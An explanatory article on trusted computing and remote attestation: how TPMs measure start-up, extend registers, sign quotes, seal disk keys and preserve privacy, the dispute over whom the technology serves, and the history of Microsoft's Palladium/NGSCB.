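# Trusted computing and remote attestation: how they work, what they prove about a personal device, and the dispute over them

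## What trusted computing is and whom it protects against

Trusted computing is a set of hardware and software designs that let a computer keep cryptographic keys from its own operator and report which software it has loaded, in a way outsiders can check. Engineers call this report a remote attestation. On a personal computer, the keys are usually held and the report signed by a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standardised component that is either a separate chip or part of the machine's built-in software. The US National Security Agency, in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), describes TPMs as available on modern computing systems and recommends version 2.0 or later.

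Suppose a customer connects a laptop to a bank. Before the bank's server gives access to the account, it requests a report of what the laptop is running. The laptop's TPM signs a record of the software that has started since the power came on, and the laptop sends this record to the server, which compares it with a list of software that the bank accepts. If the record matches the list, the session continues. If malware has altered the operating system, or the customer has deliberately installed a different one, the record doesn't match and the server refuses service.

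*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a description of such systems by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, opens with much the same example. A bank's back-end system might refuse to deal with any system that it cannot confirm is in a good state, "for some value of 'good'", and in this example the bank decides what counts as good.

### The building blocks

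A hash is a short, fixed-length number calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and if the hash function is secure, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so the hash identifies the file. In trusted computing, a measurement is the hash of a piece of code or configuration, taken before it runs. The measurements the bank accepts are its reference values.

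A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. A certificate from the TPM's manufacturer lets a bank recognise a genuine TPM in a laptop it has never dealt with before.

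Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Trusted Computing*, a Carnegie Mellon course text, explains why the operating system is a poor place to keep the private key. Anyone relying on the laptop's reports would have to assume that no intruder had taken over the operating system and copied the key, and conventional operating systems are large, full of bugs and routinely compromised. Ordinary firmware, the software stored in a device's hardware that runs before or beneath the operating system, is also a poor place because the operating system can call its functions. The TPM therefore keeps the key in separate hardware. Other software can request a signature from it but cannot read the key.

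Someone must still trust the TPM and whatever supplies its measurements. Components that are trusted without being checked are called roots of trust. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term in its glossary entry *roots of trust* as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the TPM standard, describes them as components that one must trust because their misbehaviour might go undetected. The group separates measuring, storing and reporting, and on a PC different parts do them. As Fredrikson points out, the TPM cannot observe the rest of the machine, so the first measurement comes from a small piece of start-up firmware outside it. If that firmware records a false measurement, the TPM will still put a valid signature on it.

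The word "trusted" misleads many readers because it refers to predictability. The Trusted Computing Group defines trust as the expectation that a device will behave in a particular way for a specific purpose. A hash of a piece of code doesn't show whether the code is secure. In Fredrikson's example, an operating-system loader with an undiscovered security hole produces the expected measurement every time.

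### Blocking, recording and reporting

Two different things can happen to an unfamiliar piece of code during start-up, and people often confuse them.

With Secure Boot, each stage of startup runs the next only if it has an approved signature. On a Windows PC, the firmware stores certificates, including Microsoft's, and starts only a loader whose signature matches one of them. Microsoft requires manufacturers to turn Secure Boot on by default in computers certified for Windows, according to *Control the health of Windows devices*. Secure Boot doesn't need a TPM, and it protects the computer only until the core of Windows has loaded, when other defences take over.

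In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next in the TPM and then hands over control, whatever the hash is. An unknown operating system therefore runs normally, but the machine keeps a record of having started it. The Trusted Computing Group says in its overview that a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but may not misreport the states it has been in.

Remote attestation sends the record of these measurements to another party. In Windows, it checks whether the operating system started correctly and has the right security features switched on, as Microsoft explains in *Zero Trust and Windows device health*. Microsoft calls Secure Boot proactive and this "health attestation" reactive, because a bad measurement does not stop the computer from starting. Health attestation is off by default in Windows, and a vendor of antivirus or device-management software has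 to enable it.

Even the standard's publisher, the Trusted Computing Group, has popular material that blurs the distinction between designs that block code and those that don't. Its explainer *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?* describes a blocking design, in which a device begins to boot only after its root of trust has confirmed that no malicious code is present. No signature check can confirm that, because a valid signature shows who approved the code but not whether it is harmless.

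Attestation can cover part of a machine as well as its whole start-up. A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor, isolated from the main operating system, that can run code and attest to it. The isolation is meant to stop an intruder who controls the operating system from reading or altering what happens inside. An outside party can manage the region remotely. In one case described by Birkholz and colleagues, a server examines the environment on a client device, then installs, updates or removes approved programs until the contents match its policy.

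### The alliance behind the standard

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in October 1999. Their announcement, *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join* (Business Wire, 1999), was about electronic commerce. The founders argued that companies would do more business over the internet if PCs had a common base of hardware security beneath the existing mix of products. They also promised that the specification would let a computer's owner "maintain complete control over information contained by the system".

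On 8 April 2003 the Trusted Computing Group replaced the alliance. Merritt (2003), in *New group aims to secure PCs, PDAs, cell phones*, counted fifteen companies at the launch, compared with the alliance's 190 members. AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft led the new group, which planned to extend the work from PCs to servers and phones and to write a TPM specification that would suit Palladium, Microsoft's plan for a protected mode in Windows. The TPM was then a chip costing about five dollars. IBM had shipped millions, but few other manufacturers had adopted it. The group kept the alliance's specifications and added a board and annual dues of $7,500 to $50,000. According to Fisher (2003), in *Trusted Computing Group Forms*, most members of the alliance did not know it was about to end until they received an e-mail at about the same time as the press release went out.

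In a presentation in July that year, the new Trusted Computing Group (2003) again promised to keep owners and users "in full control of their computing platform" and to leave TPM features off until the owner opted in. It also said that it defined no mechanism to prevent people from choosing what software to run. The same slides distinguish owners from users. The owner of a home computer may be the consumer who bought it, but in a company the owner may be the IT department, and the employee is only a user.

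### Two adversaries

A threat model is a statement of which attackers and attacks a security measure should stop. Trusted computing has two threat models, and much of the argument about it arises because people have different ones in mind.

In one threat model, the adversary is malware or an intruder, and trusted computing protects the device's owner. Microsoft describes how rootkits, malicious programs that start before the antivirus software and hold system-level privileges, can falsely report to compliance tools that a machine is healthy. A measurement taken before the rootkit runs, and stored where the rootkit cannot rewrite it, gives the owner evidence that does not depend on the infected software. Sealing also protects the owner, by encrypting data so that only one machine in one measured state can decrypt it. Schoen's *Trusted Computing* (2003), an analysis for the Electronic Frontier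 Foundation, a US digital-rights organisation, gives the example of a private diary. An earlier e-mail worm, SirCam, had sent files from infected computers to random strangers. If it had sent a sealed diary, the recipient could not have opened it.

A check on an employer's laptop also serves the device's owner, though it looks different to the employee who uses it. Fredrikson's company wants to know that a remote machine is its own and free of malware before giving it access to sensitive files. The employee under scrutiny did not choose the laptop's software, but the company that owns it did.

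In the other threat model, the adversary is the device's owner, and the protection benefits a third party. Birkholz and colleagues include an example among their standard uses of attestation. A manufacturer sells devices containing a machine-learning model and wants to keep the model's details from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the device has attested to the server. The customer owns the device but, by design, cannot access the protected part of it.

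Schoen gives the example of online banks in 2003, some of which claimed to require Microsoft's browser. Customers who preferred another browser set it to identify itself as Internet Explorer, and the bank could not tell the difference. Schoen counted this as a benefit to computer owners, because a company can't reliably make people use the software it chooses if it can't reliably learn what they are using. Routine attestation would reveal the substitution, because the signature would cover the software actually loaded.

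The customer's disguised browser and the rootkit's false report are technically the same, since in both cases software sends an untrue statement about the machine to someone who would act differently if told the truth. Hardware that defeats one also defeats the other, probably unavoidably, because an altered program has the same hash whether a virus or the owner altered it. Malware that has taken over a computer can do whatever the owner's account can do, so a key that the malware cannot reach is also out of reach of any program the owner can run. Microsoft says that virtualization-based security, the Windows feature that isolates sensitive code from the rest of the system, helps against a compromised operating-system core "or a malicious user with Administrator privileges".

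The one real difference between the adversaries is that an owner can open the machine and has unlimited time to work on it, while remote malware has no physical access. Microsoft notes that virtualization-based security does not try to stop a physical attacker. That limit is acceptable in a design that only has to protect owners from malware, but it is a serious gap in one that has to keep the owner out. Protecting against the owner therefore requires stronger hardware protection than protecting against malware.

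Schoen wanted to change the design to separate the two uses, and his proposal became part of the dispute over what critics called "treacherous computing". In the current design, the choice of reference values largely determines whom a deployment works against. A bank that accepted every intact operating system, including ones its customers had built and registered themselves, would be guarding mostly against malware. A bank that accepts only two commercial operating systems also shuts out some customers who have no malware, though it may not intend to and may keep the list short only because that is easier to maintain.

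### From a report to a rule

Writers on technology policy sometimes use the term "enforcement substrate" for a layer of technology that someone can use to impose rules on device owners. A device becomes one when a party learns the device's state, makes something the owner values depend on that state, and withholds it when the state is wrong.

Attestation is only the first step. Microsoft says its health attestation "only provides information" and that separate software must decide what to do and enforce the decision. In a company that uses the full arrangement, a Microsoft cloud service examines the boot measurements and issues a report. The company's device-management software checks the report against the company's rules and passes the result to the log-in service, which allows or blocks access to e-mail, files or the internal network. Birkholz and colleagues make the same division between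 a "verifier", which appraises the device's evidence, and a "relying party", which may be a different organisation and decides how to act on the result. As alternatives to refusing access outright, Birkholz and colleagues mention reducing it or flagging the machine for repair.

The refusal therefore comes from another computer, whereas Secure Boot blocks software on the owner's own machine. A laptop that fails the bank's check goes on running whatever its owner installed. Correcting a common misreading of the technology, Schoen pointed out that owners can still alter their software, and that the new risk is that other computers will then stop dealing with them. How serious that risk is depends on what the other computers offer. Customers who can move their money to a bank that runs no checks can ignore the first bank's list. A manufacturer that holds the only key to an encrypted file has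 much more power over the owner, at least until it releases the key. A failed attestation has no effect on owners who already have the program and its data unencrypted on their disk and need nothing further from anyone.

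## How a TPM measures a computer's start-up and signs a report of it

The start-up record that a bank might request from a laptop begins with the first instructions the processor runs after the power comes on. Each entry is only as reliable as the code that made it, and an earlier entry records that code.

### From the first instruction to the operating system

When a PC resets, its processor starts running firmware at a fixed location. The code there is the core root of trust for measurement. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), this code has exclusive control of the machine while it runs, so nothing else can interfere with its first measurements.

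The code hashes the next piece of firmware and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM combines the hash with the contents of a platform configuration register (PCR), a slot in its own memory that software can add to but cannot set to a chosen value. The code also adds an entry to an event log in the computer's ordinary memory, then hands control to the firmware it has just measured. That firmware measures the next stage in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.

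Osborn and Challener (2013) describe measured boot as always measuring code before running it. If measurement came afterward, a malicious program could replace itself with a clean copy before the hash was taken.

Firmware on current PCs follows a standard called UEFI, the successor to the older BIOS. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) assigns each kind of measurement to a register:

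| Register | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| 0 | The motherboard's own firmware and built-in drivers |
| 1 | The configuration of the machine |
| 2 | Other firmware drivers and applications |
| 3 | Configuration and data for those drivers and applications |
| 4 | The code that starts an operating system, and each attempt to start one |
| 5 | That code's configuration, and the disk's partition table |
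| 6 | Whatever the computer's manufacturer chooses |
| 7 | The Secure Boot policy |
| 8–15 | Measurements by the operating system |

The first code to run records its own version and the rest of the motherboard's firmware in register 0. The firmware records drivers next, and *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these come from the peripheral devices. The firmware then finds the operating system's loader on the disk and adds the loader's hash to register 4 and the loader's location to register 5. Before handing over control, it adds a separator to each of registers 0 to 7 to mark the end of its part of the record.

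The operating system's software then continues the chain. GRUB, a loader that many Linux systems use, adds every command it executes to register 8, according to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*. In *PCR Boot Events*, an example from the open-source networking project strongSwan, one start-up of an ordinary Ubuntu machine produced 136 measurements.

The specification also covers start-ups that go wrong. If the first code failed to switch on the TPM, later code could switch it on and record a false history from the beginning. The first code must therefore cut off access to the TPM until the next power cycle, or restart or disable the computer. If the firmware cannot complete one of its own early measurements, it must add an error value to all eight of its registers, which makes them useless for that session.

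A manufacturer may let the owner turn measurement off altogether, but the firmware must then disable the TPM as well. This prevents an owner who declines to produce a record from keeping the TPM available with empty registers and filling them in later.

### Extending a register

Adding a measurement to a register is called extending it, and the rule is

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

where H is a hash function and || means that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The result has the same length as the old value, so one small register can absorb any number of measurements.

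A toy version with small numbers shows how the rule works. Let H(a, b) = (7a + 3b) mod 101, where a is the old value of the register, b is the measurement, and "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. The register starts at 0. A measurement of 10 changes it to 7×0 + 3×10 = 30. A measurement of 20 then gives 7×30 + 3×20 = 270, which is 68 mod 101. If the same two measurements arrive in the opposite order, the register changes to 60 and then to 46. The final value therefore depends on both the measurements and their order.

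Now suppose that malware with a measurement of 50 has replaced the second program. The first program is still intact and measures the malware before running it, so the register goes from 30 to 57. The malware's author wants the register to read 68, as it would on a clean machine. The TPM has no command for writing 68 into the register, so the malware can only extend it again. With the toy function, that is enough, because the malware can solve 7×57 + 3b = 68 (mod 101) to find b = 58. It sends the TPM a "measurement" of 58, and the register then reads 68.

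Unlike the toy, a real TPM uses a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input to SHA-256 that produces a chosen output, and trying inputs at random would take around 2^256 attempts. No function that reduces longer inputs to 256 bits can be one-to-one, so other sequences with the same result must exist, although Osborn and Challener say that a register represents a unique sequence because the hash function is "assumed to be a one-to-one function". The security of the register relies on nobody being able to find another sequence with the same result.

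Restarting the computer clears the register, but it also returns the processor to the first code, which starts measuring again. If the malware is still in the start-up sequence, its hash goes back into the register before it runs.

On a PC, this protection covers registers 0 to 15, which only a restart can reset. The TPM standard allows software to reset certain other registers while the machine is running. Some processors can also begin a second chain of measurements without a restart, by taking control of the machine and measuring a new starting program. The Trusted Computing Group calls this a dynamic root of trust, as opposed to the static one that begins at power-on. A verifier has to take into account which kind of register each value came from.

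The register alone is hard to interpret. An evaluator who has seen a particular sequence before can recognise its final value, but with 136 measurements, a single changed setting gives an entirely different number. Evaluators therefore use the event log, in which each entry gives the register, the type of event, the hash, and often a description of what the firmware or loader measured. The log has no protection against alteration and needs none, because an altered log would no longer match the registers. The Trusted Computing Group states in its guidance that the PCR values validate the log, not the reverse.

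According to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents a widely used open-source version of UEFI, firmware must not record serial numbers, asset tags or private data in the registers. This protects privacy. It also means that two laptops of the same model with the same software and settings can produce the same values, so a verifier does not need a separate list for every machine.

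### Requesting and checking a quote

A quote is the TPM's signed statement of what selected registers contain. The exchange between a verifier and a laptop runs as follows.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that it has not used before, and sends it to the laptop with a list of the registers it wants to know about.
2. Software on the laptop passes the nonce and the list to the TPM and specifies which of the TPM's keys should sign.
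3. The TPM joins the values of the listed registers, hashes them into a single digest, puts the digest and the nonce in a message, and signs it.
4. The laptop sends back the signed message, the event log and a certificate for the signing key.
5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier replays the log. Starting from the registers' initial values, it extends each logged hash in turn, just as the TPM did, and checks that the results produce the signed digest.
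7. If they do, the verifier compares the individual entries with its reference values and decides whether the reported state is acceptable.

In the toy example, an uninfected laptop returns a log containing 10 and 20 and a signature covering 68. The verifier replays the log, calculating 30 and then 68, which matches the signed value. The infected laptop's register holds 57. If its malware edits the log to show 10 and 20, the verifier's replay gives 68, but the signature covers 57. If the malware leaves the log alone, the replay matches the signature, but the verifier finds an entry of 50 that is not on its list. The laptop fails in both cases, but the verifier learns which program caused the failure only in the second.

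The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an attacker could save a quote from before an infection and send it afterwards (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026, *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*). Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce gives only a rough time. It proves that the TPM signed the quote after the verifier chose the number, but the measurements in the quote may be much older. If a laptop started on Monday and signs a quote on Friday, most of the entries in that quote will still describe Monday's start-up. Linux's optional Integrity Measurement Architecture keeps measuring files after start-up.

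Step 3 is slightly more complicated in TPM 2.0 than in the older TPM 1.2, whose quote command returned the register values along with the digest. In TPM 2.0 the values might not fit in the reply, so the command returns only the digest and software must read the registers separately. If something extends a register between the two operations, the values won't match the digest, even if nobody has tampered with the machine. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that the laptop check its quote against the registers before sending it, and request a new quote if they don't match.

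A computer's manufacturer can provide reference values by publishing a signed version of the log that its firmware should produce, called a reference integrity manifest. Software vendors can supply hashes of their own programs. tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods*, a guide from an open-source TPM project, suggests that a data centre with many identical machines can measure one and use the result for the rest. A verifier can also judge code by its signer, if the log records it, and accept anything from a vendor it trusts. This requires a much shorter list, but the verifier still needs individual hashes to reject a signed program that later turns out to have a security hole. Such lists may be hard to keep current for ordinary PCs.

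Birkholz and colleagues give names to the parties. The laptop is the attester, and the quote and log are its evidence. Whoever vouches for the hardware, usually its manufacturer, is an endorser, and whoever supplies the expected hashes is a reference value provider. A bank that does not want to judge the evidence itself can rely on a separate verifier, commonly in one of two ways. In the "passport" model, the laptop sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and presents that to the bank. In the "background-check" model, the laptop gives the evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model reveals less about the laptop, because the bank can decide without receiving the log.

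### Linking the signature to a real TPM

Malware could generate its own key pair and use it to sign a correctly formatted quote that falsely describes a clean machine. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the signing key is inside a genuine TPM.

Each TPM holds a random number, the endorsement seed, from which it derives its endorsement key. The private half of this key never leaves the TPM. The TPM's manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half, and according to tpm2-software the certificate also gives the TPM's manufacturer, model and version. In a second certificate, the computer's manufacturer can confirm that the TPM is properly attached to a particular motherboard. Without that assurance, someone could connect a genuine TPM to different hardware and feed it false measurements.

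The TPM creates a separate attestation key to sign quotes, since the endorsement key can usually only decrypt. The attestation key signs only digests that the TPM itself has calculated. Without this restriction, malware could write a message in the format of a quote and have the TPM sign it as ordinary data. Every statement the TPM generates about its own state, including a quote, begins with a fixed marker. When software sends the TPM outside data to hash for signing, the TPM checks the first few bytes and does not let the attestation key sign the digest if they match the marker. The verifier must also check that the quote begins with the marker.

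Any program that can create keys on the TPM can create an attestation key, so a new key comes with no proof of where it is stored. The laptop gets a certificate for the key from a certificate authority through an exchange called credential activation.

The laptop sends the authority its endorsement certificate and the public half of the new attestation key. The authority checks the certificate, chooses a random secret, and encrypts it so that only the matching endorsement key can recover it. It also ties the encrypted message to the attestation key's "name", a hash of that key's public half and its properties, including the signing restriction and whether the key can ever leave the TPM. The laptop passes the message to its TPM, which decrypts it but releases the secret only if a key with exactly that name is loaded in the same TPM. The laptop returns the secret, and the authority issues the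 certificate for the attestation key.

By returning the secret, the laptop has shown that both keys are in one TPM, even though the endorsement key has signed nothing. No other TPM could have decrypted the message, and the laptop's TPM would not have released the secret for a key that existed only in software or whose properties differed from those the authority had approved.

A company that enrols its own laptops can run the exchange itself, without an outside authority. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues describe a basic protocol in which the verifier encrypts a secret to the endorsement key and then asks for a quote that includes the decrypted secret. The verifier still has to confirm that the attestation key belongs to the same TPM. Some manufacturers install an attestation key and its certificate before the computer is sold, which saves the customer this step. All of these arrangements assume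 that nobody has extracted a private key from a TPM and that verifiers would learn of any extraction.

### Proving that a TPM is genuine without identifying it

The endorsement key is unique to one TPM and lasts as long as its seed. If a laptop sent it to a bank, a newspaper and a pharmacy, the three could combine their records and recognise the same customer, even if the customer used a different name with each. Clearing cookies or changing accounts would not prevent this. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that such records could reveal personal information the user would not have agreed to share. Its specification gives control over the use of the endorsement key to a "privacy administrator", a separate role from the TPM's owner. On a home computer, one person would normally hold both roles.

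One solution is to put a trusted authority, often called a privacy CA (certificate authority), between the laptop and the services. The laptop reveals its endorsement key only to this authority and goes through credential activation. The authority then issues a certificate confirming that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM, without identifying which one. The laptop can repeat this with a new attestation key for each service, so the bank and the pharmacy see unrelated keys.

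The weakness is that the authority sees the endorsement key each time and could keep a list of every attestation key it has certified for each TPM. If it shares that list or an intruder steals it, both past and future transactions lose their anonymity. The authority also has to stay in operation, since a laptop can't get a new certificate without it.

Direct anonymous attestation removes the need to trust an authority with this information. Birkholz and colleagues describe it as a way to remove identifying information from evidence while still letting the verifier check that the device belongs to a large set. The TPM enrols once with an issuer, which may be its manufacturer, and the issuer signs a secret number held by the TPM without seeing the number. For each later attestation, the TPM proves mathematically that it holds a number signed by the issuer, without revealing the number or the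 signature. The verifier learns that an enrolled TPM made the proof, but cannot tell which one, even by working with the issuer.

Complete anonymity does not suit every service. A bank may want to notice that ten thousand new accounts all come from one machine. The scheme therefore lets the verifier supply a fixed label for the TPM to use in its proof. All proofs from one TPM under one label carry the same pseudonym, and a different label produces an unrelated pseudonym. The bank can then recognise a returning laptop, but it cannot link the laptop's pseudonym to the one the pharmacy sees if the two use different labels.

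Direct anonymous attestation is the stronger design, but a verifier cannot assume that every TPM supports it. Laboratories certify the security of PC TPMs against a published profile. According to the revision history in Common Criteria (2025), the scheme's elliptic-curve version became an optional package in that profile in September 2021, so a manufacturer can have a TPM certified without it.

Neither solution hides the details about the software in the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence reveals a great deal about a device's internal state, and that an attacker who learns that the device is running a weak version of some firmware can choose an attack to match. A log with more than a hundred entries may also be distinctive, so the owner of an unusual machine with a home-built operating system might be recognisable from it even if the signature is anonymous.

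### Sealing a disk key to a measured state

The TPM can also use these registers to control access to data, without any outside party. In sealing, the TPM decrypts data only if chosen registers hold the expected values. The most familiar use is disk encryption, where BitLocker in Windows can use the TPM to unlock the disk during start-up so that the owner does not have to type a separate password.

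When the owner turns on disk encryption, the operating system generates a key for the disk and gives it to the TPM with a list of registers and the values they should have. The TPM encrypts the disk key under keys that depend on its own secret seed, and the operating system stores the encrypted key on the disk. At the next start-up, the loader passes it back to the TPM. The TPM compares the registers' current values with the required ones and, if they match, releases the disk key.

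A thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot unlock it, because that computer's TPM has a different seed. If the thief starts the stolen laptop from a USB stick, the firmware measures a different loader into register 4, and the TPM withholds the key, provided the owner's system sealed it to that register. If the thief simply turns the laptop on, the disk unlocks, but the thief still has to get past the login screen. Some owners therefore also require a PIN before the TPM releases the key.

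Sealing can also limit access to one stage of a start-up. In the toy example, data sealed to a value of 30 is available after the first measurement. Once the second measurement changes the register to 68, no program can unseal the data until the computer restarts. The Trusted Computing Group describes firmware that seals a secret to the value a register has just before the separator, so the operating system, which starts after the separator, can never obtain the secret.

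A PC has many registers because of sealing. An attestation verifier reads the log and can accept some differences, but sealing uses only the register values and either succeeds or fails. The Trusted Computing Group says a few registers would be enough if they were used only for attestation, since they would serve only to validate the log. Sealing works better when measurements are sorted by type into separate registers, so that a program can seal to the firmware and loader and ignore other changes, such as a changed setting.

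The choice of registers is a compromise between protection and convenience. A firmware update changes register 0, which makes a disk key sealed to that register unavailable even though nobody has attacked the machine. The owner must then type a recovery key, unless the update software prepared for the change. Sealing to register 7 causes fewer interruptions because that register records the Secure Boot policy, which most updates don't change. But it offers less protection against an old, vulnerable loader that still has an approved signature.

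With disk encryption, the owner's operating system chooses the required state. But the mechanism lets any program seal the data it handles, including one that a film distributor supplies, and it may require a state that the owner would not have chosen.

### Separate chips, firmware TPMs and the two versions of the standard

The TPM standard defines commands and behaviour, and manufacturers choose the hardware. A discrete TPM is a separate chip with its own processor and memory, connected to the rest of the computer by a slow bus. A firmware TPM is a program that runs on hardware it shares with other functions. In the version the Trusted Computing Group describes, the main processor runs the TPM's code in a special mode, and the hardware reserves part of memory that can be accessed only in that mode. Intel's firmware TPM instead runs on a controller inside the chipset. Software on the computer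 sends the same commands to either kind of TPM.

Discrete and firmware TPMs differ in what an attacker has to defeat. A discrete TPM's connection runs along the motherboard, so someone who opens the laptop can try to read a disk key as it crosses. TPM 2.0 can encrypt this traffic, but only if the software enables it. A firmware TPM has no such exposed connection. The safety of its secrets depends on its isolation from everything else on the same silicon, and on firmware that may be more complicated than a small dedicated chip would need. A discrete TPM is not necessarily safer, though. tpm2-software mentions a timing attack, TPM-Fail, that worked against some hardware TPMs.

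Both kinds contain firmware that can have bugs and need updates. Until recently, users could only assume that a TPM was running the right firmware version. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025), a revision of the standard gives users a cryptographic way to check the version. This helps a verifier exclude TPMs with known flaws, but it cannot detect undiscovered ones.

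Two main versions of the standard are in use. TPM 1.2 relied on the SHA-1 hash and RSA keys. Researchers have since found ways to construct different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and a TPM 1.2 cannot use another hash for its registers. TPM 2.0 allows a choice of algorithms. It can keep several sets of registers, called banks, each with its own hash function, and the firmware extends every measurement into all the active banks. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page also lists more flexible authorisation and simpler management among the improvements. Software written for one version must be changed to work with the other because their commands have different formats.

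The freedom to change algorithms is useful now because a sufficiently large quantum computer could break both RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that many TPMs use. D'Onghia and Lioy conclude that measured boot needs only modest changes, chiefly longer hashes such as SHA-384, while attestation needs new signature algorithms. The latest version of the standard adds them. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), endorsement keys can now use ML-KEM, a method for sharing secrets, and attestation keys can use ML-DSA, a signature method. The methods differ because, in credential activation, the endorsement key only has to recover a secret and the attestation key does all the signing.

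A companion specification sets out what a PC's TPM must support to count as ready for quantum attacks, according to The Quantum Insider's *TCG Defines Requirements for PQC-Ready Trusted Platform Modules*. The Trusted Computing Group's president, Joe Pennisi, expects the industry to take some time to migrate fully. Until a computer has a TPM with the new algorithms, its quotes depend on the older signatures.

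## Microsoft's Palladium and NGSCB, from design to cancellation

A TPM quote can show a bank that a laptop started an unaltered copy of Windows, but that copy still contains bugs that an intruder can exploit. In 2002 Microsoft announced a plan, called Palladium, to attest instead to much smaller software that would run beside Windows. It renamed the plan the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB) in 2003 and never shipped most of it. The plan still shaped version 1.2 of the TPM and was a main target of the dispute over trusted computing.

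### A second, smaller system

In 2003, England, Lampson and three other Microsoft engineers published a technical description of the design, *A Trusted Open Platform*. The paper explains that one error among the tens of millions of lines of code in a mass-market operating system can defeat all its access controls. Game consoles and set-top boxes reduce this risk by making it hard to run unapproved software. The engineers wanted stronger protection on a PC that could still run any software.

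Microsoft's engineers proposed to divide the machine into two sides. Windows would run on one side with its usual drivers and programs. On the other, a small operating-system kernel called the nexus would host protected programs called agents. Software called the machine monitor would keep the two sides apart. A share-trading program, for example, could leave its charts and menus in Windows and give an agent the credentials that authorise trades, so that a virus that took over Windows could not read them.

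The nexus loads from a Windows session that is already running, possibly days after the computer starts, according to *dangers of TCPA/palladium* (Biddle, 2002), an e-mail from the project's leader to a cryptography mailing list. The hardware measures the nexus as it loads, so a verifier does not have to trust the BIOS or Windows.

The design also protected input and output. The hardware would encrypt keystrokes on their way to the nexus and let an agent display information that other software could not intercept. Without these protections, a virus in Windows could record a password before it reached the agent or show the user a false version of what they were approving.

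All this required changes to the processor, the chipset, the graphics hardware and the USB connections, as well as a security chip. Microsoft expected TPM 1.2 to serve as that chip, because the existing version, 1.1, lacked functions the design needed.

### Authenticated operation

England and colleagues call their principle "authenticated operation". Any software may run, but access to data depends partly on which program requests it. Traditional access controls check only the user. Under this principle, the owner of a household accounts file could let one finance program open it and block all other programs, including others the owner runs.

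In the simplest case, a program's identity, or code ID, is the hash of its code. But an interpreter's behavior depends on the script it runs, so its code ID should cover both. Similarly, a program started with debugging allowed should have a different code ID from the same program with debugging off.

Sealing works much as it does in a TPM, except that the program sealing a secret names the code ID of the program that may read it. The reverse operation, Unseal, returns both the secret and the code ID of the program that sealed it. An agent can therefore reject an encryption key planted by an attacker, who could otherwise read everything the agent encrypted with it.

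A new version of the nexus cannot read the old version's secrets, the same problem that a firmware update causes for a sealed disk key. England and colleagues offer two solutions. The administrator can type in the new version's code ID, and the old nexus then reseals its secrets to that ID. Or the old nexus can contain a public key and accept any new version that comes with a statement signed by the matching private key. The second method is easier, but it lets whoever holds the signing key decide which future software can read the data.

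Quote lets an agent make a signed statement that includes its code ID. Abadi and Wobber, in *A Logical Account of NGSCB*, show how a bank could use this to confirm a transfer. The customer starts in an ordinary browser, which may be infected. An agent opens an authenticated connection to the bank, receives an image of the transfer and displays it through the protected path. The customer clicks OK, and the agent reports the approval to the bank. In Abadi and Wobber's notation, the bank can conclude:

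K_T | C_NEX | C_NCA says s

Here s is the statement that the customer approved the image. C_NCA and C_NEX are the code IDs of the agent and the nexus, and K_T is a temporary key that the security chip creates at each start-up and certifies with its permanent key. The vertical bars mean that the chip attests to a statement from the nexus, which attests to a statement from the agent. The bank accepts s if it trusts the manufacturer that certified the chip, the vendor that certified the nexus and the author that certified the agent. A virus could prevent the transfer, but it could not forge the customer's approval without defeating the chip, the nexus, the agent or the protected paths.

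The formula does not include Windows. Biddle pointed out that a service could therefore insist on a particular agent, but could not refuse a customer for running some other program, because it had no reliable way to find out. The nexus could identify the agents it hosted, but Biddle promised that Microsoft's nexus would not disclose them without their permission, and that anyone could check this in its source code. A service that demanded a different nexus might have learned more.

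In a July 2003 technical FAQ, Microsoft (2003) rejected the claim that NGSCB would force people to run only approved software. The nexus played no part in starting the computer, so it could not block an operating system, a driver or an ordinary program. *Palladium summary?*, a description from July 2002, says that existing versions of Linux would run too. An application that used the nexus could require a signed licence before it would run, but it could not impose that requirement on other applications. Viruses would run in Windows as before, and Microsoft told users that they would still need antivirus software.

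### Owners who open the machine

England and colleagues did not require the hardware to resist physical tampering, because such protection costs money and they judged that most attacks on users came through software. Microsoft stated in the FAQ that it had not designed NGSCB to withstand hardware attacks by someone in control of the machine, which includes the owner.

An owner who succeeded in such an attack could obtain everything sealed on the machine and, in the worst case, its private attestation key. With that key, the owner could make any computer pass for a genuine NGSCB machine. Others could notice and revoke a key posted on the internet, but if the owner kept it private, England and colleagues expected that detecting the compromise would require something like a physical inspection.

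How much weak hardware would matter to an outside party depends on whether the rule that party wants to enforce can tolerate a few exceptions. Suppose a million people buy a protected film and one in 100,000 extracts the keys. About ten people can then make unprotected copies, and a single copy on the internet is enough for everyone else. England and colleagues therefore warn film distributors to assume that some customers will get around the protection. But a software company that uses the same machines to make customers pay a monthly rent can tolerate ten people who avoid paying, at least until somebody turns the attack into a cheap product.

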